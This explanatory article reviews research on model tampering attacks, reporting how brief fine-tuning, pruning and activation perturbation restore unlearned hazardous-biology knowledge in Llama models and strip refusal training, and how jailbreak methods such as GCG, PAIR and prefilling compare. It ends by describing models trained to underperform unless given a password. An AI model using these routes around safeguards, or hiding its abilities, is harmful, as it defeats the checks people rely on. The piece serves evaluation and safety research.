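# Model tampering attacks as a way to evaluate what language models can do

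## Why testing with prompts alone can understate what a model can do

To look for dangerous abilities in a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), evaluators usually write or generate prompts and check whether the model responds with anything harmful. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argued in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that evaluators should also alter the model itself and check what it produces afterward.

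Zora Che of the University of Maryland, Stephen Casper of MIT and their thirteen coauthors call such alterations model tampering attacks. Their central claim is that tampering brings out abilities that prompts miss, and that a model's performance under tampering gives a rough, mostly cautious forecast of how it would hold up against prompts that nobody has tried yet.

### Weights, activations and further training

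A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called its *weights* (or parameters). Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and each later layer uses its own weights to compute new lists from the previous layer's. These intermediate numbers, called *activations*, exist only while the model runs and differ from prompt to prompt.

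*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt *x* with a desired response *a*. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights θ in small steps to make the desired responses as probable as possible. Formally, it looks for a change Δθ that minimizes the sum of −log *p*(*a* | *x*; θ + Δθ) over all examples. The procedure is the same whether a developer or an attacker picks the responses.

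*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a variant of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains small added matrices. In a layer with a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, full fine-tuning can change all million entries. LoRA might instead train a 1,000 by 10 matrix and a 10 by 1,000 matrix, which have only 20,000 entries in total, and add their product to the grid.

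Developers rely on fine-tuning to make models safer. In *refusal training*, they teach a model to decline harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. *Unlearning* goes further, aiming to remove a body of knowledge, such as the biology useful for making weapons, while keeping everything else. If an unlearned model fails a biology test, it may have lost the knowledge or merely stopped displaying it, and we can't tell which from the test alone. *Capability elicitation* is the attempt to bring out an ability that a model has but does not display.

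An *input-space attack* changes only the text that goes into the model. A *weight-space attack* changes the model's weights, either by fine-tuning or by pruning, which deletes the least important ones. A *latent-space attack* changes the activations as the model runs, without changing the weights. Che and colleagues include changes at the embedding layer in this category. Model tampering covers both weight-space and latent-space attacks.

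### What an unsuccessful search shows

Suppose an evaluator tries a thousand prompts and scores the harm in each response. The highest score establishes that the model can do at least that much. It sets no ceiling, since the next prompt might score higher. If *S* is the set of prompts tried, *X* the set of all possible prompts and *h*(*x*) the harm in the response to prompt *x*, then

max *h*(*x*) over *S* ≤ max *h*(*x*) over *X*,

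and further testing can only push the left side up. An evaluator who finds nothing dangerous has learned that this particular search failed.

Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist who later coauthored the model tampering paper, gives a toy example in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (2024). A cooking assistant is asked how to get french fries out of hot oil and how to get a cake out of the oven. Asked plainly, it recommends a utensil for the fries and gloves for the cake, and its risk score is 0. If the user adds that the kitchen has no utensils, it might recommend using fingers for the fries, which raises the score to 0.5. If the user adds that there are no gloves either, the score reaches 1. The assistant is the same in all three measurements, and the score rises only because more effort went into the prompt.

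The gap can be just as wide outside toy cases. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and instructions around it), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

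In an October 2024 talk, *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, Casper applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's safety report on its o1-preview and o1-mini models. OpenAI had reported that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Casper did not dispute this, but pointed out that it describes a minimum level of harm.

An evaluator cannot test every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different strings of twenty tokens, and real prompts are much longer. Testing a random sample of prompts does not help much either. It gives a good estimate of how a model behaves on average, but it can miss the rare prompt that an attacker is looking for.

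Automated search does better than sampling, but it is harder with text than with images. In image recognition, an attacker can compute how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the result and follow that gradient towards a failure. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts, so gradient methods for prompts have to rely on approximations. Activations are continuous numbers, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly.

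Barnett and Thiergart argue that when the concern is human misuse, an evaluator needs to find only the worst behaviour that attackers will manage to find, not the worst that is possible in principle. The evaluator therefore has to search better than the attackers do. This is hard when both have the same access to the model, but an evaluator who can fine-tune it has an advantage over attackers who can only prompt it.

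A search over prompts, however thorough, leaves out part of what attackers can do if they can also fine-tune the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and change it at will. Some companies keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning through an API, an interface through which customers upload examples and get access to a modified model. Private weights can also be leaked or stolen.

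### The analogy with buildings

To address this, Che and colleagues borrow a principle from safety engineering that safety-critical systems should be tested under stresses at least as extreme as those expected in use. Their example is a building designed to carry several times its intended load. They cite Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson's *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (2006), an article on how engineers and toxicologists use safety margins.

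In *Safe Design* (2006), Hansson, a philosopher of technology, describes the engineering practice of using safety factors. A safety factor is the ratio between the largest load a structure can bear without a specified type of failure and the load that will act on it. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the heaviest load it will meet. The margin covers heavier loads and weaker materials than the designers foresaw, errors in their theory, human mistakes and "possibly unknown failure mechanisms". The last item is close to the aim of the tampering paper, which is to protect against attacks that the evaluator has not thought of.

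But a model that withstands fine-tuning could in principle still give way to a prompt. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the two may work through different mechanisms inside the model, and there is no common scale for comparing their strength. A bridge that holds forty tonnes also holds twenty because both loads apply the same kind of stress. For different kinds of stress, Hansson notes that engineers may require separate safety factors, such as one against plastic deformation and another against fatigue.

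Toxicology, the other field in the 2006 article, may be the closer parallel. To set a safe dose for people, toxicologists often take a dose that did not harm animals and divide it by a safety factor, because people may respond differently. Applying tampering results to another kind of attack requires a similar extrapolation, and only experiments can show how large the safety margin should be.

Fine-tuning can put new information into a model. If the training examples teach biology, a higher biology score afterwards does not prove that the model had the knowledge before. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that evaluations should inject as little information as possible, whether through prompts or through changes to the weights. *Benign fine-tuning*, which uses harmless and unrelated text, comes much closer to meeting that standard than training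 on the suppressed subject does.

Engineers also know far more than language model developers about the conditions their products will meet. A commenter on the online essay *we need a science of evals* observed that aircraft are safe because their designers know the environments in which they must fly, and that those environments vary in far fewer ways than a language model's. The engineers Hansson describes are also not usually held responsible for sabotage. He treats it as an open question whether safe design includes protection against criminals and terrorists, whereas deliberate misuse is the main concern for language models.

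Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes a balance between having too little safety margin and paying for margin that nobody uses. A company that holds back a closed model because it fails under fine-tuning is adding such a margin, which is worthwhile only if the failure is evidence of how the model would respond to prompts. The analogy is therefore a good reason to test beyond expected use, but not a reason to believe that a model that withstands fine-tuning will also withstand prompts.

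Tampering attacks also don't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that fine-tuning works as a test where people can supply training examples, and that nobody can supply examples of an attack no human has discovered. Someone may also find a stronger tampering attack later, just as someone may find a stronger prompt. Che and colleagues offer a conservative estimate that tends to overstate a model's vulnerability to prompts. That tendency is an empirical finding and could fail to hold for the next model.

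### Two questions about two kinds of threat

The paper examines how vulnerable language models are to tampering itself. This matters for models whose weights are open or might leak, and for models that customers can fine-tune through an API. The evaluator carries out the same kind of attack a real attacker would, so the result needs little interpretation. If a short fine-tuning run restores hazardous knowledge to an open-weight model, people who download the model can do the same.

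The paper also examines whether evaluators can use tampering to learn about weaknesses to *unforeseen* prompts. That question concerns every model, including those that users can reach only through a chat window. In his 2024 talk, Casper hypothesized that successful tampering probably exploits the model's existing circuitry for the harmful behaviour, and that some rare input the evaluator never tested might activate the same circuitry.

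Casper, Ezell and colleagues cite several earlier studies of image-recognition models in which resistance to latent-space attacks accompanied resistance to input-space attacks. Language models might not show the same link, and a closed model's failure under fine-tuning is bad news for its ordinary users only if the link holds. By his 2025 talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper was confident enough to suggest that resistance to brief fine-tuning could form the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for closed models.

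### From ten examples to a journal article

Researchers knew well before 2025 that fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering eleven categories prohibited by the two companies' usage policies, and used GPT-4 to score the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to put the safeguards in, but fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction.

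Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the models on harmless, ordinary instruction-following datasets also weakened their safeguards, though less than harmful data did. They suggest that the models may forget part of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it. A company that customises a chatbot therefore risks weakening its safeguards by accident. Evaluators can use the same effect to disturb a safeguard without supplying any harmful material.

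Developers did not necessarily test their models against tampering attacks. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults) include no tampering attacks on either model. OpenAI ran such tests on its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025.

Outside auditors of the leading models generally had *black-box* access, meaning they could only send prompts and read the responses. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for giving auditors *white-box* access, which includes the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune, even when the public would only get black-box access. To keep the weights from leaking, auditors could work at the developer's premises or through an interface that runs their tests without letting them copy anything.

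*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the results of black-box tests are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over tampering, because a user could get the same harmful answer that a prompt produced in a test, whereas a harmful answer from a modified model leaves the evaluator to work out what it means for the unmodified one. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Che and colleagues likewise propose tampering as an addition to prompt-based testing.

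Their own project went through several versions. In an October 2024 talk, Casper described a draft with 50 models and ten types of attack, under the name "model manipulation". *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, a version by twelve authors, appeared at a workshop at that year's NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It covered only unlearning, tested eight unlearning methods against five input-space attacks and five manipulation attacks, and reported that 50 steps of LoRA fine-tuning could undo the best of those methods.

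The February 2025 preprint used the new name, "tampering", and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper that July. The revisions added a sixth tampering attack and a parallel experiment on nine models to study refusal training, and lowered the number of fine-tuning steps in the headline result from 50 to 16. They also added two private attacks, one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and one from the company Haize Labs. Both organisations had staff among the three new authors. The private attacks tested the forecasting claim more strictly, because most of the team had no access to the institute's attack.

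## How the 2025 experiment restored suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They applied eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology, then tried eleven attacks to bring that knowledge back.

The researchers measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 0.25. Llama scored 0.70 before any unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a later study that used the same benchmark, notes that the questions test factual knowledge related to biological weapons. They don't directly measure whether a model could help someone make one.

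The benchmark's makers also assembled two collections of scientific papers. The *forget set* contains 24,453 papers on the hazardous topics, including those the makers drew the questions from. The *retain set* contains 66,360 papers on general biology. It excludes every paper in the forget set, and the makers used keywords to screen out papers on the questions' topics.

For each unlearning method, Che and colleagues trained Llama on 1,600 passages from the forget set, with up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as examples of what to preserve. They saved eight checkpoints per method (copies of the model at evenly spaced points in training), which gave them 64 models with different degrees of unlearning. The 65th was an existing public model from the developers of TAR, one of the methods.

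### The defences and the attacks

Gradient Difference, the simplest of the eight methods, trains the model to get worse at predicting the forget set while staying good at predicting other text. Five methods act on the activations:

- Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disturbs the activations that hazardous text produces and preserves those that harmless text produces.
- RMU with latent adversarial training does the same while an adversary perturbs the activations during training.
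- Representation Noising pushes the hazardous activations towards random noise.
- Representation rerouting (RR), also known as circuit breaking, turns them at right angles to their original direction.
- PullBack & proJect applies projections that do as much damage as possible on the forget set and as little as possible elsewhere.

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, and trains the model to withstand that.

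Five of the attacks change only the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to choose which tokens to swap in a string added to the prompt. BEAST builds its string by searching for tokens to which the model assigns high probability. In an adapted version of PAIR, a second language model writes an addition to the prompt and revises it based on how well it worked. The fifth attack is a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand.

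The other six attacks tamper with the model. Two perturb the activations, one at the embedding layer and one at a deeper layer. Another prunes 15% of the weights. The last three are forms of fine-tuning: benign LoRA on Wikipedia text, LoRA on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

Che and colleagues made every attack universal. They optimized the prompts and perturbations on 64 questions they had set aside, then applied the same attack to every other question. They did this because an attack tailored to each question could push the model towards the right letter whether or not the model contained the relevant knowledge. The right letter varies from question to question, so a fixed push towards "B" would leave the score near chance.

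A universal attack can still make a model better at taking tests. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Its researchers ran universal latent-space attacks on models that had never learned the hazardous material. The attacks raised scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect that the attacks taught the models shortcuts.

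*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* raises a related worry, that an adversarial prompt could itself supply the answers. In an earlier study, a 100-token adversarial prompt had raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits of information, and encoding the answers to 55% of the questions would take about 1,430, so the prompt is large enough to contain them. However, the search that produced the prompt had used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the other answers.

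### Scoring the unlearning

A model that has forgotten everything would also fail a biology test, so Che and colleagues subtracted any loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in utility) / (original WMDP-Bio − 0.25)

Utility is a weighted average of three benchmarks. MMLU and AGIEval use multiple-choice questions and count for a quarter each. MT-Bench uses long written answers and counts for half because it is the only one that measures fluency. The score's denominator is the drop in WMDP-Bio that would bring the model to chance. An unmodified model scores 0, and a model that falls to chance on WMDP-Bio without losing any utility scores 1.

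RR had the best score. It lowered WMDP-Bio from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44. Llama's utility fell by about 0.01, from about 0.65 (0.64/4 + 0.41/4 + 0.78/2) before unlearning to about 0.64 (0.61/4 + 0.44/4 + 0.76/2) after RR. The score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96.

TAR lowered WMDP-Bio almost as much, to 0.28, but left the model hardly able to write. Its MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and random output scores 0.1. The 0.38 drop in utility offset nearly all of the 0.42 drop in WMDP-Bio, leaving an unlearning score of 0.09.

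### What the attacks brought back

For each method, Che and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and three of the eight methods.

| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
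| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

An evaluator who had only the five prompt attacks would have concluded that RR worked, because the best one raised its score by just two points, to slightly above chance. The best tampering attack raised it by forty points. Prompt attacks raised ELM's score more than RR's, and tampering raised it to the original model's score under the same kind of attack. The five methods not shown all scored 0.39 or lower after the best prompt attack and between 0.57 and 0.67 after the best tampering attack.

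TAR was the exception, as eight of the nine fine-tuning runs raised its score by ten points or less. Che and colleagues give it little credit for this because the model could barely form sentences, so the result doesn't show that it can protect a useful ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) proposes distinguishing such collapse from real resistance by comparing how much unlearning changed a model on the forgotten subject with how much it changed the model in general. In its tests on the similar Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed the model mainly on the forgotten subject, and modest retraining restored an average of about 27 points across biology and cybersecurity questions.

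Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. In the shortest run, Che and colleagues fine-tuned for a single step, meaning one update of the weights, computed from a batch of 64 examples. Even that raised WMDP-Bio scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

According to the paper's main text, every fine-tuning run used at most 128 examples and at most 16 steps, the number in the paper's headline result. But an appendix table lists four runs on 400 examples, one with 25 steps and three with 50. These longer runs may be left over from the 2024 workshop version. The results table doesn't show which run produced each method's highest score, so some of those scores may have taken more than 16 steps. The single-step result doesn't depend on the longer runs.

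### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new knowledge, so these gains alone don't prove that the unlearned models had kept the old knowledge. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), an earlier study of relearning, requires that the training text in its experiments give no direct information about the test questions.

Some of the fine-tuning runs did not meet that condition because they used the forget set, which includes the papers the questions are based on. These runs could have taught a model some answers, though probably not most of them. *SHRED* (2026) found that a substantial share of WMDP questions depends on knowledge outside the forget set. About 93% of the correct answers in WMDP-Bio shared at least one long keyword with the papers, but many of those matches were coincidental.

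The single-step run is better evidence of recovery because it used the retain set of non-hazardous papers. It trained on 64 passages of at most 512 tokens each, or at most about 33,000 in total. On a test of 1,273 questions, a 25-point gain is about 320 more correct answers. So little text on other topics seems unlikely to have supplied them.

The best tampering attack raised the original Llama model's score by one point, although the model was still getting 30% of the questions wrong. If brief fine-tuning taught much new biology, the score should have risen more.

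Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found the same pattern in Zephyr-7B, another open-weight model. RMU had lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on ten samples from the retain set brought it back to 61.6%.

The researchers also restored the score without changing any weights. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models to find the directions in which unlearning had shifted them, then removed those directions while the model ran. The score rose to 64.7%, which strongly suggests that the unlearned weights still held most of the knowledge. With NPO, a different unlearning method, the same technique recovered less than half of what the model had lost.

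Related text might still help a model work out facts it has really lost. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They made the model unlearn all the facts, fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. For every unlearning method that had left the model's other abilities largely intact, accuracy on the remaining fifth returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning could not have taught the model those facts, so it must have kept them.

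Deeb and Roger also explain why a step count is weak evidence by itself. To interpret a recovery in 16 steps, researchers need a baseline for how many steps a model that had truly lost the knowledge would take. Che and colleagues had no such baseline, because all 65 of their models were derived from a Llama model that knew the material.

For comparison, *Deep Ignorance* describes models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not improve these models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking in a model that had learned the material. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the forget set. The comparison is indirect because these are not Llama models. Still, if unlearning had removed the knowledge from Llama, a single step of fine-tuning on unrelated biology should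 not have brought it back.

It is less certain how much of each gain reflects knowledge of biology and how much reflects skill at multiple-choice tests. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes an experiment with Phi-1.5, a small model that predates a set of questions about fictitious authors. Fine-tuning the model on questions about some of these authors improved its accuracy on questions about the others, even though its training data could not have covered them. Che and colleagues fine-tuned on papers rather than quiz questions, so their gains are less likely to come from this kind of test practice.

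The same critique shows that the measured recovery depends on how answers are scored. Fine-tuning restored the original WMDP-Bio score when scoring used the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, but recovery was weaker when scoring compared the probabilities of the full answers, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. The multiple-choice gains in the 2025 experiment are therefore good evidence that much of the knowledge survived unlearning, but they don't show that the models could explain it in their own words.

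### What the attacks cost

Che and colleagues counted passes through the model to compare how much compute the attacks used. A forward pass turns text into an output, and a backward pass computes the gradient.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Embedding or latent perturbation | 600 | 600 |
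| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The researchers caution that the number of passes isn't a consistent measure of computation, because the attacks used text of different lengths. One fine-tuning pass could also process 64 passages at once. The range for fine-tuning again excludes the longer runs in the appendix, but even 50 passes would be far fewer than the thousands that gradient-guided prompt search required. The handwritten prompt needed no passes, but people spent time refining it.

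An evaluator with access to the weights can therefore add several fine-tuning attacks to a prompt search at little extra cost.

Che and colleagues released the 64 models they had trained, along with the evaluation results for each. Other researchers can use them to repeat the attacks or score the answers differently without doing the unlearning themselves.

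## How well tampering predicts what prompts can elicit

Che and colleagues make two separate claims about what tampering can reveal about prompts, and different attacks support them.

The first claim is that pruning, benign fine-tuning and perturbing the activations tend to raise scores most on the models that are most vulnerable to prompts. The second is that fine-tuning on biology papers gives a conservative estimate of what prompts can elicit, because it nearly always raises a model's score at least as much as prompts do.

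A tampering attack can raise scores at least as much as the best prompt without predicting that prompt's effect, and it can predict the effect without raising scores as much. An attack that raised every model's score by 40 points might always do at least as well as the best prompt, but it would not show which models were weak against prompts. An attack that always raised scores by half as much as the best prompt would predict that prompt's effect perfectly, but its scores would always understate what prompts can elicit.

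### Which attacks rise and fall together

For each of the 65 unlearned models, Che and colleagues compared the gain in WMDP-Bio score under a tampering attack (*x*) with the gain under the most successful of the five prompt attacks (*y*). They then computed a weighted correlation across the models:

*r* = Σ*w*(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ*w*(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ*w*(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x̄* and *ȳ* are weighted averages, and the weight *w* is the model's unlearning score, so models that had lost their general abilities had little influence. A value of 1 means the two gains lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning all tended to correlate positively with the best prompt attack.

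Prompt attacks generally correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.78 to 0.97, than tampering attacks did with prompt attacks or with each other. Pruning and benign fine-tuning behaved most like the prompt attacks that use no gradients.

Of the 65 models, 64 are snapshots from eight training runs, so they are not independent cases. Che and colleagues report p-values near zero for several correlations, but say they use these only for "geometric intuition" and not as formal hypothesis tests. They also warn that models from other families may behave differently.

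The researchers also used principal component analysis to look for common patterns in the gains from 11 attacks on 65 models. Three weighted combinations of the attacks accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had varied independently and by equal amounts, three would have accounted for about 27%. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

That conclusion needs some caution because the method gives more influence to columns with a larger spread. The paper describes centering the columns but not rescaling them, and fine-tuning on biology papers produced by far the largest gains. The leading component mainly separates that kind of fine-tuning from everything else. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect the strength of fine-tuning rather than a mechanism it shares with prompts. In an appendix, Che and colleagues interpret the weaker correlations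 as evidence that tampering and prompts work through different mechanisms. The two kinds of attack may well partly overlap, but the component analysis can't show by how much.

### What a cautious estimate leaves out

To test the second claim, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks, one with LoRA and one on all the weights, with the best of the five prompt attacks. The fine-tuning attack matched or beat the prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

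The size of the difference varied widely. The table shows the gain in percentage points for the best checkpoint of each unlearning method, calculated from the scores before and after attack.

| Method | Gain from best prompt attack | Gain from best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|
| ELM | 14 | 47 |
| Gradient Difference | 2 | 42 |
| RR | 2 | 40 |
| Representation Noising | 1 | 36 |
| PullBack & proJect | 1 | 33 |
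| RMU with latent adversarial training | 7 | 32 |
| RMU | 8 | 31 |
| TAR | 1 | 8 |

RR reached 0.66 under tampering and 0.28 under prompts. An evaluator who used 0.66 to estimate the risk from prompts would have erred on the side of caution, overestimating it by 0.38 based on what anyone has shown so far. The tampering results would also have ranked RR and RMU in the wrong order for prompts, because RR gained more than RMU under tampering but RMU gained four times as much as RR under prompts.

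A better prompt might close some of that gap. The five prompt attacks were a small sample, and each had to make the same addition to every question. Che and colleagues also tried prompts containing many examples and prompts translated into other languages, but left them out because they consistently failed in this setting. We can't tell from this experiment whether other prompts could reach RR's remaining 38 points.

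The best prompt attack can score higher than the best tampering attack, so the highest tampering score is not an upper bound. On the original Llama model, which is not one of the 65, the best prompt attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack 0.71. Later papers have sometimes overstated the finding. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, which shares two authors with the tampering paper, cites the 2024 workshop version for the statement that fine-tuning attacks "establish an upper bound" on the success of other attacks. Its reasoning is that changing the weights gives an attacker the most flexibility. But an attacker who can change the weights in any way still has to find a useful change, and a short fine-tuning run covers very few of the possible changes.

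### Harder tests of the forecast

The UK AI Security Institute's private attack was a stricter test of the forecast than the five prompt attacks. The correlations were weaker, although pruning and benign fine-tuning still tracked the private attack. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models, compared with 64 for the five prompt attacks.

The institute also had its own test of dual-use biology, separate from WMDP-Bio. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.64, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the other for reasons unrelated to tampering. To remove this effect, Che and colleagues predicted each model's score on the institute's test from its WMDP-Bio score, then checked whether tampering gains on WMDP-Bio could predict the remaining differences. The relationship was weak for most attacks, with pruning and benign fine-tuning again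 the exceptions. The researchers conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks, even when the original and new tasks both concern hazardous biology.

Che and colleagues also simulated an evaluator who can run only a few attacks and has to estimate the worst that prompts could elicit. They used linear regressions to predict the largest gain from any of six prompt attacks, including the institute's, from the results of a few other attacks. To test each regression, they held out every model trained with one unlearning method, fitted the regression to the rest, and predicted the results for the held-out models. They also withheld one prompt attack at a time from the predictors.

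With four predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. Squaring these correlations suggests that the share of variation explained rose from roughly 59% to 69%.

However, the comparison gave tampering an advantage. It compared the best combination of prompt attacks with the best combination drawn from all the attacks, including those same prompt attacks. There are 5 ways to pick four of the five prompt attacks, but 330 ways to pick four of all eleven attacks (five prompt and six tampering), so the larger group has many more chances to contain a combination that fits well by luck. Che and colleagues also point out that all five of the best three-attack combinations included some tampering, but with six attacks of each kind, 200 of the 220 possible combinations do too.

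The researchers suggest that the experiment may instead underestimate the value of tampering. The two most effective prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had results that correlated at 0.88, so when one was withheld, the other could stand in for it. A new attack might not resemble any of the evaluator's existing attacks so closely, and tampering could then add more.

Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of how well prompt attacks do on average. If the 0.06 increase is real, tampering helps estimate the worst case.

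### Models trained to refuse

Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight, including the original, had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and one to comply with any request. This time the attacks were *jailbreaks*, or attempts to get around a refusal, and an automated grader called StrongREJECT scored how far each model complied.

Three components explained 96% of the variation, but nine models can differ along at most eight independent directions once the data are centered, which makes that figure less impressive. The researchers found no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks, and note that nine models are too few for strong conclusions. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on eight of the nine models. The exception was the model trained to comply with everything, which presumably had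 little refusal left to remove.

The team also used Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that runs over several turns of conversation. Success under tampering correlated with success under Cascade but did not tend to exceed it. The correlation rests on the same nine models, so it calls for the same caution as the lack of correlation with the other prompts. Whether tampering gives a conservative estimate depends more on the second result, that it did not tend to exceed Cascade. The tampering tests used a single turn, but people who misuse a chatbot can continue the conversation.

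Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested the prediction claim separately on 33 open models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi models. They combined six prompt-based attacks into a simulated attacker that made 727 attempts at each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a request as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked. They then asked whether three much cheaper tests could predict the results:

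- an attack on the embedding layer;
- *prefilling*, which supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue;
- the harmful request itself, with no changes.

Across several model families, embedding attacks predicted how vulnerable the models were to the simulated attacker, which supports one of the correlations in the tampering paper. But the unmodified requests predicted the order of the models even better. Across families, their rank correlation with the simulated attacker was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

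This worked even though unmodified requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the simulated attacker could break almost every time. The small differences between these low rates were enough to rank the models when the researchers used at least 50 requests. With fewer requests, many models scored exactly zero, and embedding attacks gave a better ranking. Embedding attack results also had a more linear relationship with the size of the risk.

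Both tests are much faster than the full set of attacks, which took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end processor. An embedding attack took about five seconds, and an unmodified request took one second. An evaluator who only wants to know which of several chatbots is easiest to jailbreak may therefore not need access to the weights. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) also predicts vulnerability without tampering, by comparing models' responses. It found the same pattern among 100 versions of a single Gemma model that differed only in their standing instructions.

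Beyer and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so their results neither support nor weaken the conservative-estimate claim.

### Could fine-tuning support a safety case?

In his April 2025 talk, Casper said that fine-tuning is empirically "just as good or better" than any other way of bringing out a harmful capability that a language model has, even one hidden behind an unknown trigger. His proposal to base a safety case for closed models on resistance to brief fine-tuning depends on this claim.

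Prompts sometimes did better than fine-tuning in the tests with Cascade and the institute's private attack, which is some evidence against the general statement. These two tests most resembled an attack the evaluator had not foreseen.

The experiment also barely tested the inference that the safety case would rely on, which is that if fine-tuning fails to bring out a capability, prompts will fail too. Fine-tuning succeeded on nearly all the unlearned models, and those successes can't show whether prompts fail when fine-tuning does. The relevant cases are models that withstand fine-tuning while remaining useful. TAR largely resisted both fine-tuning and prompts, which fits Casper's argument, but it was not a useful model.

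To test elicitation techniques, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. They measured each model's real ability with the password, then checked how much of it each technique recovered without the password. They hid the abilities either with standard password training or with a more robust method based on circuit breaking, the technique behind RR.

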